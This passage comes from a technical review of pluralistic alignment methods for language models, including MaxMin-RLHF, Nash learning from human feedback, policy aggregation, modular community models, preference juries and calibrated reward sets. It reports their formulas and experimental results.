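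The worst-off rule also needs a common zero point for the groups' rewards, which comparisons don't provide. Without one, an arbitrary constant in one group's reward can determine which group training protects, and only weighted averages are well defined.

Training with MaxMin-RLHF also takes extra computation, because the algorithm runs every group's reward model at each step but learns from only one. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to mix policies after training them separately, mentions "notable practical limitations" of MaxMin-RLHF.

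### Weights that follow the lagging groups

A softer rule gives every group some weight at every step, and more to the groups that have done badly so far. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) designed such a rule for federated training, in which groups keep their data on their own machines. A central server sends the policy's answers to each group. A small model there predicts how the group would answer the same question, scores the policy's answer by how well it matches that prediction, and returns only the score.

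The server turns each group's past score h into a weight:

weight of group g = exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all groups).

If two groups have past scores of 0.9 and 0.7, they get weights of 12% and 88%. At 0.82 and 0.80, the weights are 45% and 55%. The server then combines the current scores with Park and colleagues' exponential formula, adapted to use a separate weight for each group instead of a single α. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, it switches to a plain average. Every group's score measures the same thing, how well the policy's answer matches the group's own, so the missing zero point is no longer a problem. But this assumes that an equally good match is worth the same to everyone.

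Srewa and colleagues tested the rule on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using 2,554 questions from Pew's international surveys and treating each country as a group. When the model had to predict how people would divide over the answers, the adaptive weights, the plain average and a minimum rule all had an average error of 0.05 on the main measure, and an error of 0.06 for the worst-served country. When it had to rank the answers, the adaptive weights gave the best average match, at 0.61 against 0.58 for the plain average and 0.53 for the minimum rule, but the plain average did slightly better for the worst-served country, at 0.47 against 0.45. The researchers concede that these surveys may be an easy case, because the countries' views may not conflict much.

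The minimum rule in this experiment gives each answer the lowest score that any country gives it, which a developer could compute before training. MaxMin-RLHF instead compares the groups' averages over the whole policy. The minimum rule's poor results here are therefore little evidence about how well MaxMin-RLHF works. The adaptive weights do belong in the training objective, because they depend on how the policy has treated each group up to that point.

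*APPA*, a follow-up by the same team (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), reports clearer gains. It smooths the past scores over time, keeps the adaptive weights active for longer, and covers three families of small models as well as a second survey with US demographic groups. The worst-served group's score rose by up to 28% over plain averaging. On the international survey, Gemma-2-2B reached an average match of 0.861 and a worst-country match of 0.843. The minimum rule sometimes scored higher. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, it had the better average on one US task, 0.823 against 0.780. With Llama-3.2-3B, it gave the worst-served group a little more, 0.294 against 0.285, but the average was considerably lower.

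Both studies use models that predict each group's answers. The same predictions provide the training scores and the standard for the final evaluation, so the evaluation would not catch a mistaken prediction for a country. All the tasks were multiple choice, where a match is easy to define. Defining a group's score for an essay is much harder, and Srewa and colleagues name long-form writing as future work.

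### Training as a contest between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model and doesn't divide people into groups. The preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. With enough data, its predictions for two responses don't depend on which other responses were in the dataset, unlike the scores from pooled comparisons.

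The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′),

where P(π preferred to π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. This is a game between two players with the same options, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. Some policy does guarantee half, and when both players use it they are in a Nash equilibrium: neither can gain by switching. No rival policy can beat it with this population as the judge.

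Munos and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, A, B and C, and three types of people. The first type always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each type chooses at random on the other pairs. When the first type makes up 32% of people and the others 34% each, a reward model fitted to their choices scores A slightly above the rest, and with a negligible KL penalty the trained policy always answers A. When the first type makes up 36% and the others 32% each, the policy always answers B. The Nash policy changes little between the two cases, giving A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32% in the first, and 32%, 32% and 36% in the second.

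Voting theorists have known this solution since the 1960s as the maximal lottery, a rule that returns probabilities over the options instead of a single winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces it, as long as people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random. If one option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability, and adding an option that loses to it doesn't change this. The maximal lottery is also the only rule of its kind that satisfies the conditions of Arrow's theorem once they are restated for probabilities.

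An experiment with Gemma 2 2B tested this using a question about favourite colours. Two people in five ranked red first, then green, then blue. The other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count, which adds up pairwise wins, gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, although a majority put blue first. After training on 2,048 synthetic comparisons, the RLHF model answered red almost every time, while the model trained by self-play, a form of Nash learning, answered blue. When green was removed from the data, the RLHF model switched to blue and the self-play model still answered blue. When the preferences formed a perfect three-way cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green by chance.

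People could dispute that blue is the right answer. Two people in five rank it last and nobody ranks red last, which is why Borda favours red. A majority that agreed on every question would win all of them under a maximal lottery, so Nash learning doesn't protect a permanent minority the way MaxMin-RLHF is meant to.

Training needs an opponent that improves along with the policy. In the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The update is

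new π(y) ∝ opponent(y) · exp(η · P(y preferred to the opponent)),

where η is the size of the step. This looks like the RLHF solution with a win rate in place of the reward, and at any one step each response does have a single score. But the scores change as the opponent changes, so no fixed reward could stand in for them.

If Nash-MD can set each response's probability separately, the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, the divergence is guaranteed to be below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. Many older methods for such games converge only on average, so a developer would have to store a long series of past models. Nash-MD needs only the latest policy and the reference model.

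On a text summarisation task, a large Google model acting as judge preferred the best Nash-MD policy to an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. Pure self-play won 49% against the same baseline, and a policy that trained only against the fixed starting model won 15%, so the results depended heavily on the training opponent. Munos and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods rely on different learned models, and a full comparison would have to account for the quality of those models. The experiment also used a single model as judge, so it is better evidence of whether the training works than of how it treats people who disagree.

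Training can be simpler than this description suggests. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that Nash-MD is equivalent to a version of identity policy optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that learns directly from comparisons. The online form of IPO, which collects judgements on fresh responses as the policy changes, moves towards the Nash equilibrium.

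In *EGGROLL-IPO* (2026), Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues use the same loss to let a population contribute its preferences directly to training. They argue that AI companies choose to align models to documents they write themselves, but that the usual training method reinforces this choice. In that method, the computers sharing the work have to exchange large arrays of numbers, which makes it impractical for each to bring in different people's preferences. With evolution strategies, each computer instead tries a random variation of the model and sends back a score for how well it did, and the shared model moves towards the more successful variations. A large-scale version called EGGROLL needs only one number from each computer, so volunteers could supply computing power, questions and judgements of their own.

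The remaining problem is what that number should be. If workers report +1 for a preferred response and −1 for a rejected one, the shared model follows the Borda count again. With the online IPO loss, its target is the maximal lottery. The IPO loss outperformed the ±1 score in three controlled experiments by Lamerton and colleagues, on cyclic preferences, irrelevant options and convergence over whole sequences of text. These experiments tested the voting rule, but training a capable assistant from the preferences of a large public would be a much bigger undertaking.

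### How much average utility each method can lose

Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee on average utility than standard RLHF, even though it isn't designed to maximise average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that people may get only a quarter of the achievable average utility.

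They give each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assume Bradley–Terry choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′))).

Here β is the Bradley–Terry temperature, not the strength of the KL penalty. With a larger β, people more reliably pick the response they prefer. At β = 5, someone whose utilities for two responses are 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable with anonymous data. Take β = 5 and many possible responses. About 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The few people with strong feelings exactly offset the many with weak ones, and every pair of responses splits the population 50–50. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it. Gölz and colleagues show that,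 if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. At β = 5 it is 2.53.

Nash learning matches this bound exactly. The proof starts from the fact that the Nash policy has a win rate of at least half against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Over the relevant range, the curve σ lies between two straight lines, so a win rate of at least half limits how far apart the two policies' average utilities can be. The guarantee holds for any population, any way of sampling the comparisons and any limit on the KL divergence from the reference model.

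Standard pooled training methods such as RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most on the order of β². With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in β, and it has no bound if the two responses in a comparison are not sampled independently.

An example adapted from their proof shows how this happens. Let β = 5 again, and let 97% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. C makes up 99% of the sampled responses, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. B gets the higher score because it beats C 3.6% of the time and A only 3.2%, since the 3% strongly prefer B to C. Now suppose the reference model almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps the trained model from producing it much more often. RLHF then picks B over A, which gives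 an average utility of 0.03 instead of the 0.19 that A would give. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins 71% of the time.

The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the responses that people compared and those the reference model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. When each person makes two or more comparisons, the lower bound applies only to rules that give little probability to a response that loses every majority contest. Defenders of explicit pooling recommend methods that link each person's answers and estimate how strongly they feel, and such methods can avoid this bound.

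### Voting over whole policies

MaxMin-RLHF needs rewards on a common scale, and Nash learning avoids this requirement by keeping only win rates. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) keeps each person's full reward function but uses it only to rank policies by average reward. Ordinary voting rules could combine these rankings if there were a finite list of policies to rank.

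There are infinitely many policies, so Alamdari and colleagues measure rank by volume. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a many-sided solid containing every possible policy. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that give that person a lower average reward. Multiplying someone's rewards by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves this share unchanged.

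In a small invented example, one prompt has three possible responses, and each of three people dislikes a different one and doesn't mind the other two. A policy assigns a probability to each response, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. If a policy gives the response someone dislikes with probability p, that person would find a share (1 − p)² of all policies worse. The even mix sets p to one third for everyone, so each person prefers it to 4/9 of all policies, about 44%. Any other mix gives someone the response they dislike more often.

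Suppose one of them now describes the same objection as ten times as serious. If the developer maximises the sum of rewards, the policy stops giving the response that person dislikes. If the developer protects the worst-off, the policy gives that response 5% of the time and each of the other two 48%. The ranks haven't changed, so a rule based on them still picks the even mix.

Alamdari and colleagues build several rules on these ranks. The most egalitarian, max-quantile, picks the policy whose lowest rank with any person is as high as possible. They prove that, for any number of people with any preferences, some policy ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the alternatives for every person. A Borda version picks the policy with the highest total rank, and an approval version picks the one that reaches a chosen rank for the most people. Computation is a serious obstacle. Finding the policy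 that is the favourite of the most people is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, and even a good approximation is hard to find. The max-quantile rule is much easier to compute, given a way to estimate volumes.

In their experiment, a single inspector monitors five warehouses, each of which can be normal, risky or in the middle of an incident. Simulated stakeholders care about different warehouses and state their penalties on randomly different scales. With one stakeholder per warehouse, the researchers measured inequality by the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximising total reward gave 0.44, protecting the worst-off gave 0.29, and the Borda and max-quantile rules each gave about 0.02. The researchers deliberately introduced the scale differences and then evaluated everyone on a normalised scale, so this ordering is expected, but the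 size of the gap shows how unequal the results of a rule meant to protect the worst-off can be when the scales don't match.

Because ranks are unaffected by rescaling, they can't distinguish a person who exaggerates from one who really does care ten times as much. Ranks would also be harder to use with language models. The warehouse problem has 243 possible states, and the researchers estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies. A random policy over text would produce gibberish, so nearly every sensible policy would rank close to the top for everybody, and the ranks would give little information about which sensible policy people prefer.

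### Changing the rule afterwards

All these methods build the rule for combining preferences into the finished policy. A developer has to train the policy again if they trained for a Nash equilibrium and later decide to protect the worst-off, or if they discover that the list of groups left somebody out. Adaptive weights don't avoid this retraining, because they stop adapting when training ends.

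Developers can reuse some earlier work when the objective or the policy's responses change. The group rewards from MaxMin-RLHF can serve a different objective. Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to remain useful through several rounds of training and take in new data between them, whereas a reward model needs relearning each time the policy's responses shift. People's values also change, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues worry that a policy trained once will become outdated. They propose updating it with each new batch of preferences, but they leave developing the method to future work and note that it would have to resist sudden swings and deliberate manipulation.

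## The case for separate models combined when an answer is produced

If the models stay separate until a question arrives, a developer can change the rule for combining them without retraining any of them. Developers use ordinary methods to train a model for each community or person, based on that community's writing or that person's judgements. A combiner, which can be a summarising model, a selector, a weighted mixture or a vote, then turns the models' outputs into an answer. The same trained models work with any of these combiners. A large group can't outweigh a small one during training, because their models are trained separately. If a group turns out to be missing, developers can train a model for it without changing the others.

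People who don't control the main model can also use this approach. Companies offer many of the most widely used models only as a service, so outsiders can't retrain them with a pooled reward or a new objective. Outsiders can still send such a model a question along with comments from smaller models they trained themselves.

Separate models take more compute to run, since several of them have to process every question. The case for them also assumes that each model represents its community or person well and that the combiner passes on what the models produce. Most of the evidence concerns combiners that work on text, votes or answer probabilities, though developers can also merge the weights of separately trained models or multiply their policies together.

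### Six community models and a larger one

The experiments in *Modular Pluralism* used six community models, all copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with seven billion parameters. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each copy on a different body of text, either news or social media posts from the political left, centre or right. When a question arrives, each community model writes a comment on it, and a larger model produces the answer.

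The larger model summarises the comments for an Overton answer and picks one to work from for a steered answer. For a distributional answer, it answers the same question six times, each time after reading a different comment. This gives six probability distributions over the possible answers, which the system mixes:

d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ.

dᵢ is the larger model's distribution over answers given comment i, and the weights wᵢ sum to one. Suppose three communities have weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the larger model answers yes with probabilities of 80%, 30% and 50% given their respective comments. The mixture then answers yes 55% of the time. Because the larger model produces every dᵢ, its leanings affect all of them, and a community model influences the result only to the extent that its comment changes the larger model's distribution.

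Feng and colleagues tested the system with six larger models, including ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2. They compared it with the larger model alone, with a prompt asking for diverse values and perspectives, and with a router that sent each question to a single community model. To score Overton answers, they used a dataset that pairs situations with the values at stake, and checked automatically whether each value appeared in the response. Coverage of the listed values rose by 68.5% on average. Against the strongest alternative, it rose by 27.8% for Llama 2 13B and 50.3% for ChatGPT, the two models they examined most closely. These gains are relative, and the improved answers still covered only about 15% of the listed values with Llama 2 13B and 29% with ChatGPT.

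Steering also improved. In one task, the model had to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. With ChatGPT as the larger model, balanced accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 55.5% for the best alternative. In another task, the model had to predict the most common survey answer among Americans with a given attribute, such as a religion or an income level. The lead was smaller here, at 56.4% to 53.1%. Across the two models, the relative gain was largest for political party (12.8%, compared with an average of 8.9%), which is consistent with the material the community models learned from.

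To evaluate distributional answers, the researchers compared the system's answer probabilities with how people in different countries answered the same survey questions. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance fell by 14.9% on average, and on moral dilemmas it fell by 16.1% relative to the strongest alternative. Aligned models tend to be highly confident, which is appropriate when one option is plainly better but not when people are divided. The conflicting comments reduced that confidence.

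### Adding a missing community

In the survey results, the distance fell by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria, as one would expect from community models trained mostly on American and other Western text. Feng and colleagues used this gap to test whether developers can add a group later. They trained one more model on descriptions of Asian cultural norms and added it to the existing pool, then separately did the same with an African model. The Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by an average of 5.2%, and the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same, and neither the larger model nor the original six needed further training.

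Adding a whole set of models had mixed results. When one cultural model per continent was added to the six political ones, coverage of values rose from 29% to 38% with ChatGPT and from 15% to 25% with Llama 2 13B. But the cultural models made steering worse on the survey of Americans. The larger model has to pick a single comment for that task, and each irrelevant comment is one more it could wrongly pick. Adding a model for a new community can therefore make the system worse for people whose own model hasn't changed.

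Building a model for a community also requires a body of that community's writing. Feng and colleagues expect large collections of such writing to be hard to assemble, and point out that people who belong to several communities raise further problems. Their community models learned to continue news articles, posts and cultural descriptions, which is different from learning which responses a community's members would prefer. The text may also not represent the community well, since editors decide what a newspaper prints and a few prolific users can dominate a forum. A model for a whole continent represents the people who live there only coarsely. A model trained on hateful posts is as easy to add as any other, so somebody has to decide which communities to include and how much weight each one gets.

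### How much reaches the answer

A community model is of little use if the larger model doesn't use its comments, so Feng and colleagues checked whether each comment was reflected in the final response. On average, 51.2% were, with a higher rate for social media models (57.7%) than for news models (44.7%). They found no significant bias against the left, the centre or the right. The larger model also added content of its own, as 33.8% of the sentences in the responses followed from none of the comments.

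So even a community with its own model has only about an even chance of seeing its comment reflected in the answer. A third of the text comes from the larger model, which the community had no part in training and which was usually aligned in the ordinary way, on pooled feedback. Some of that text may be useful, since the larger model can supply a perspective that all six comments missed. But separate training only keeps a community's preferences from being averaged away in the community models, and the larger model can still average them away when it summarizes the comments.

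Results from a later benchmark suggest that summarizing the community models' answers can lose more than those models add. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions on health, where culture, religion and personal values often lead people to different conclusions. One situation is abstaining from vaccination, for which the listed values are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. The researchers tested eight larger aligned models with the same community models as before. All eight covered more of the listed values when simply asked for diverse perspectives than when combined with the community models. Seven of the eight also covered more on their own with no special instruction.

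The measure favours long answers. The checker reads one sentence at a time, so longer answers have more chances to match a value, and a summary that packs several arguments into one sentence may get credit for none of them. Prompted ChatGPT wrote 11.6 sentences on average, while ChatGPT summarising the community models wrote 5.2. Dividing each coverage score by the number of sentences reverses the order for six of the eight models. This correction is crude, because the first few sentences of any answer are likely to cover the most obvious values. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared 100 pairs of answers. Of the methods compared with the community models, prompting did best according to both, although the human judges rated the community models more favourably than GPT-4 did.

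Shetty and colleagues also scored the six comments before the larger model summarised them. Together the comments covered 47.8% of the values, while the finished answers covered between 15% and 25%. The comments contain more text, so length again explains some of the gap. The researchers attribute much of it to the larger model, which treated comments differently depending on where they appeared in its input. If they are right, improving the summariser would help more than improving the community models.

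The results were mixed on the other two kinds of pluralism. Prompting and the model alone were the two best methods for steering. The community models were more competitive at matching a population's distribution of answers, and in some cases they did best. This makes sense because that task uses the weighted mixture and doesn't require a summary.

### Perspectives without communities

Two later systems keep the summariser but replace the trained community models with something that takes fewer resources. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduced EthosAgents, in which a language model invents six characters for each situation. Each character has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role in the situation. One example is a "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who works in a public health system and believes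 in a duty to reduce harm to the population. A small model then writes a comment as each character, and the larger model combines the comments as before.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, work inside the model that writes the comments. As a language model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. For each of 31 values, such as tradition, fairness or honour, the researchers compared activations on passages that took opposite stances on the value and found a direction v that separates them. Adding a multiple of that direction to an activation h,

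h + λv,

pushes the text towards the value, with λ setting how hard. For each question, VISPA selects the six most relevant values and writes a separate comment for each one. Pushing in several directions at once would make the text unstable, which is why the values stay separate until the larger model combines the comments.

The next table gives the percentage of listed values covered by answers to the health situations. It leaves out Qwen2.5-14B, for which Zhong and colleagues report two different figures.

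| Larger model | Model alone | Prompt for diverse views | Six community models | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

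Both systems beat the trained community models in every row. But neither team compared its system with the prompt for diverse views, which is the strongest simple alternative. EthosAgents does worse than the prompt in four of the six rows. VISPA beats the prompt in all six, and also with Qwen2.5-14B, but its lead is only two to three points for five of the seven models. Human judges favoured VISPA over EthosAgents in 55 of 100 situations and EthosAgents over VISPA in 15, with 30 ties.

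Choosing relevant values made little difference to coverage. With Llama 2 7B, six values picked at random covered 34.0%, against 35.9% for the six that VISPA selected, so most of the improvement came from writing several steered comments. Selection mattered more for matching a population's answers, where it cut the distance from 0.279 to 0.183. In EthosAgents, adding characters brought diminishing returns. With Qwen2.5 7B as the larger model, one character covered 38.0% of values, three covered 43.7% and six 44.3%.

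These results support combining several perspectives when the model answers, but they are weaker evidence for giving each community its own model, because nobody's judgements went into the invented steward or the direction for honour. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped responses and miss the subtler differences between groups. A benchmark that counts how many values an answer mentions would not detect this, because an answer can mention the duty to protect others but describe it in a way that nobody who feels that duty would recognise.

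### A jury of personal reward models

Conitzer and colleagues proposed a simulated vote in which models of individual people choose among candidate answers, so no summariser is needed. Freedman (2026) builds a complete pipeline on this idea in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* and calls the personal reward models a jury.

The jurors share a small set of reward components, much as in Park and colleagues' version of pooling. A method called LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) learns the components from everyone's labelled comparisons, and each juror then needs only a few weights. But Park and colleagues merge the personal rewards into a single score before training, while Freedman keeps every juror's reward and uses it only to rank the candidate answers to each question. She cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights.

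The vote uses only rankings, so it needs no common scale or zero point. But like the rank-based rules for whole policies, it ignores how much each juror cares.

Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting to count the jurors' votes. This method counts first choices, eliminates the candidate with the fewest, passes those ballots to each juror's next choice, and repeats until one candidate is left. Language models often write near-duplicate answers, which can split the vote under simpler rules. Suppose 55 of 100 jurors favour an answer that the model has written in two versions, with 30 putting one version first and 25 the other. The remaining 45 jurors favour a different answer. Plurality voting elects the answer with 45 votes. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the version with 25 votes and passes those ballots to the other version, which wins with 55.

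She tested the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She used six moral concerns as the reward components: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She set the typical weights for each century by hand and included two camps in each, such as a traditionalist majority and a reformist minority in the 16th. The system estimated each person's weights from 20 comparisons, and the estimated rewards ranked pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Juries of 30 then voted on ten answers to each of three questions, and she repeated each vote with 200 randomly drawn juries.

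The make-up of the jury greatly changed the outcome. On whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, the 16th-century jury chose a refusal on religious grounds. The 20th-century jury chose a gradual extension of the vote to women who had worked in the war effort, and the 21st-century jury chose full and unconditional rights. Each jury's choice was the same under all four voting rules tested.

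When the jury was drawn evenly from the three centuries, the winner depended on the voting rule. Plurality and instant-runoff voting most often elected the religious refusal, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule most often elected the gradual extension. On the marriage question, a strict doctrine of the husband as head of the household won under the first two rules, and a milder version won under the other two. Jurors from the 16th century agreed with each other much more than the rest did, which probably helped their favourites collect first choices. The results also depended partly on chance. On women's rights, the most frequent instant-runoff winner won only 67% of the 200 draws.

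Freedman picked instant-runoff voting because it prevents near-duplicate options from splitting the vote. In this experiment, the choice of voting rule also determined whether a mixed jury endorsed any political rights for women. A developer who picked a rule for its technical behaviour would have settled that question unintentionally.

The historical results deserve little weight. On witchcraft, the mixed jury chose an answer calling on magistrates to root it out, under every voting rule, and so did the 20th-century jury. This happened because the weights were set by hand and there were few answers to choose from. The experiment shows how the system responds to its settings, and Freedman presents it as a proof of concept.

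### Keeping the jury up to date

The pipeline's main purpose is to let a system keep up with changing values. Freedman imagines a widely used AI built in 1956 and aligned to the values of the time. If updating it meant collecting a new dataset and retraining, its owners would be tempted to delay, and old norms would persist through the system. With a jury, they can recruit new people, ask each a few questions, fit a handful of weights and retire the oldest jurors, without changing the language model or the shared reward components.

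She proves a limit on how far such a jury can drift from the current population. Suppose developers recruit new jurors in every round and keep those from the last ω rounds. If the population's values move by at most δ between rounds, then

distance from jury to population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

Estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, and sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors. The last term measures how out of date the jury is, which is at most 2δ if it keeps five rounds and 5δ if it keeps 11. Keeping more rounds adds jurors and so reduces sampling error, but the developer has to balance this against how out of date the jury can become.

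The bound measures people's values only as far as the fixed reward components can express them. If a society comes to care about something that none of the original components captures, adding jurors won't capture it either, and the developer has to relearn the components. The jury can also choose only among the answers the language model proposes, so no voting rule can select an answer that a minority would have preferred if the model never writes it. Freedman counts this division of labour as a safety advantage, because the language model can only propose answers and has to satisfy many different reward models at once, which makes a flaw in any one of them harder to exploit.

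### Matching the split without knowing who is who

A jury needs comparisons labelled with the person who made them. With anonymous data, developers can instead learn a set of reward functions that disagree as often as people do, like the set Shapira and colleagues use. Halpern and colleagues call this property pairwise calibration. Each reward function has a weight, and the weights sum to one. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, reward functions with 70% of the weight should score it higher. The set is perfectly calibrated if the shares match for every pair of responses. Developers can then train a separate policy on each function, and a system that picks one of these policies at random for each answer will sometimes answer the way the 30% prefer.

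Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with the exact shares known, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that, to keep the average squared error below ε, the number of reward functions needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of how many people there are. They also prove that developers can drop the reward functions that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. This protects against extreme views, but it measures extremity by distance from everyone else, so it could also remove a small minority's unusual but harmless preferences.

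To build a set in practice, they train the first reward function on the share of annotators who chose each response, which many datasets discard in favour of the majority verdict. They train the next one on the remaining error, readjust the weights, and repeat. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward functions predicted the split among annotators better than any single function could by predicting a unanimous choice for every pair, and the gains tapered off at around six. This is a fairly low bar, because a single Bradley–Terry reward can also predict shares between 0% and 100%, and the main comparison doesn't include those predictions.

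The reward functions differed from each other. When each ranked the same 100 responses to a prompt, the correlation between two functions' rankings ranged from about −0.3 to 0.7 on one dataset and from 0.2 to 0.5 on another. The researchers looked at which of the 100 responses each function scored highest, rather than training a separate policy for each function.

Calibration on pairs also doesn't fully determine how people rank three or more responses. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so two reward functions that fit one population are perfectly calibrated for the other. But a system that picks a function at random and gives its favourite response would answer A or C for the first population, and B or C for the second. If it learned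 the wrong pair of functions, half its answers would be a response that is nobody's favourite, and it would never give the one that half the population likes best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between two responses can't distinguish such populations and that annotators would have to rank longer lists. They don't claim that their reward functions correspond to real groups, so a community has no way to find its own function in the set and correct it.

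### Good predictions, poor guidance

Training a separate policy for every reward function is practical for a few communities but very expensive for thousands of individuals. It is cheaper to keep one language model and use each person's reward model to guide it as it writes. At each step, the system takes the most likely next words, adds each word's score from the reward model to its score from the language model, and writes the word with the highest total. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether a reward model that predicts a person's choices well also guides the text well.

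They needed a task with a known right answer for each person, so they used researchers' abstracts and the titles of those papers. The team trained the reward models to score a researcher's real title above the title of a similar paper by somebody else. The guided language model then wrote a title, and they measured how many words it shared with the real one. The next table gives the results for a language model with seven billion parameters.

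| Method | Accuracy at predicting the preferred title | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| Personal reward model (LoRe) | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| One reward model for everybody | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Similar examples by the same person in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The two reward models differed by almost 20 points in accuracy, but this made no difference to the titles, and neither improved much on the unguided language model. When the reward model for everybody was used to compare its own guided results with unguided ones, it scored the guided ones higher 99.9% of the time, so a developer who relied on it as the judge would have wrongly concluded that guidance worked very well. Rezk and colleagues suggest that one badly scored word can make the rest of the text go wrong, even if the scores are right on average. With the smallest language model, which had half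 a billion parameters, guidance did beat examples in the prompt, 41.4 to 40.0. Examples did better at three billion parameters, and their advantage grew with larger models.

Freedman's jury ranks finished answers, which is closer to what reward models learn to do, so poor word-by-word guidance isn't direct evidence against it. The accuracy figures are more troubling, because the jury relies on the same LoRe method. Rezk and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from a diverse group of people, where each new person had supplied about 15 comparisons. LoRe predicted new people's choices 66% of the time, compared with 78% for a single reward model for everybody, and none of the personal methods they tried on that dataset did better than the single model. On a dataset of text summaries with 100 comparisons per new person, LoRe was right 83% of the time and the single model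 74%.

Ten comparisons may therefore be too few for preferences as varied as those in PRISM, and a jury built on them could rank answers less faithfully than a pooled reward would. Putting each person's examples in the prompt is a serious alternative. It keeps each person's data separate until the model answers, requires no reward model, and lets a developer add a person by storing a few more pieces of text. For a divided population, the developer would still have to generate an answer for each person and find a way to combine the results.

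## Whether moving the combining step changes the result

A developer who knows three people's rewards could average them and train one model, or train a model for each person and combine the three models when producing each answer. If both methods led to the same policy, the developer could choose between them on cost and convenience. Averaging does lead to the same policy either way, under conditions that real training meets only roughly. With votes or rules that protect the worst-off, moving the combining step can change which answer is chosen.

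An example from Shirali and colleagues is small enough to calculate every case. Three equally common types of reader give these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reader B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but medium summaries narrowly win when comparisons are pooled. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A and C each choose medium over short 73% of the time and B does so 5% of the time, so medium wins 50.3% of comparisons. It wins by the same margin against long. Medium also wins a majority vote, because two of the three readers prefer it to each alternative.

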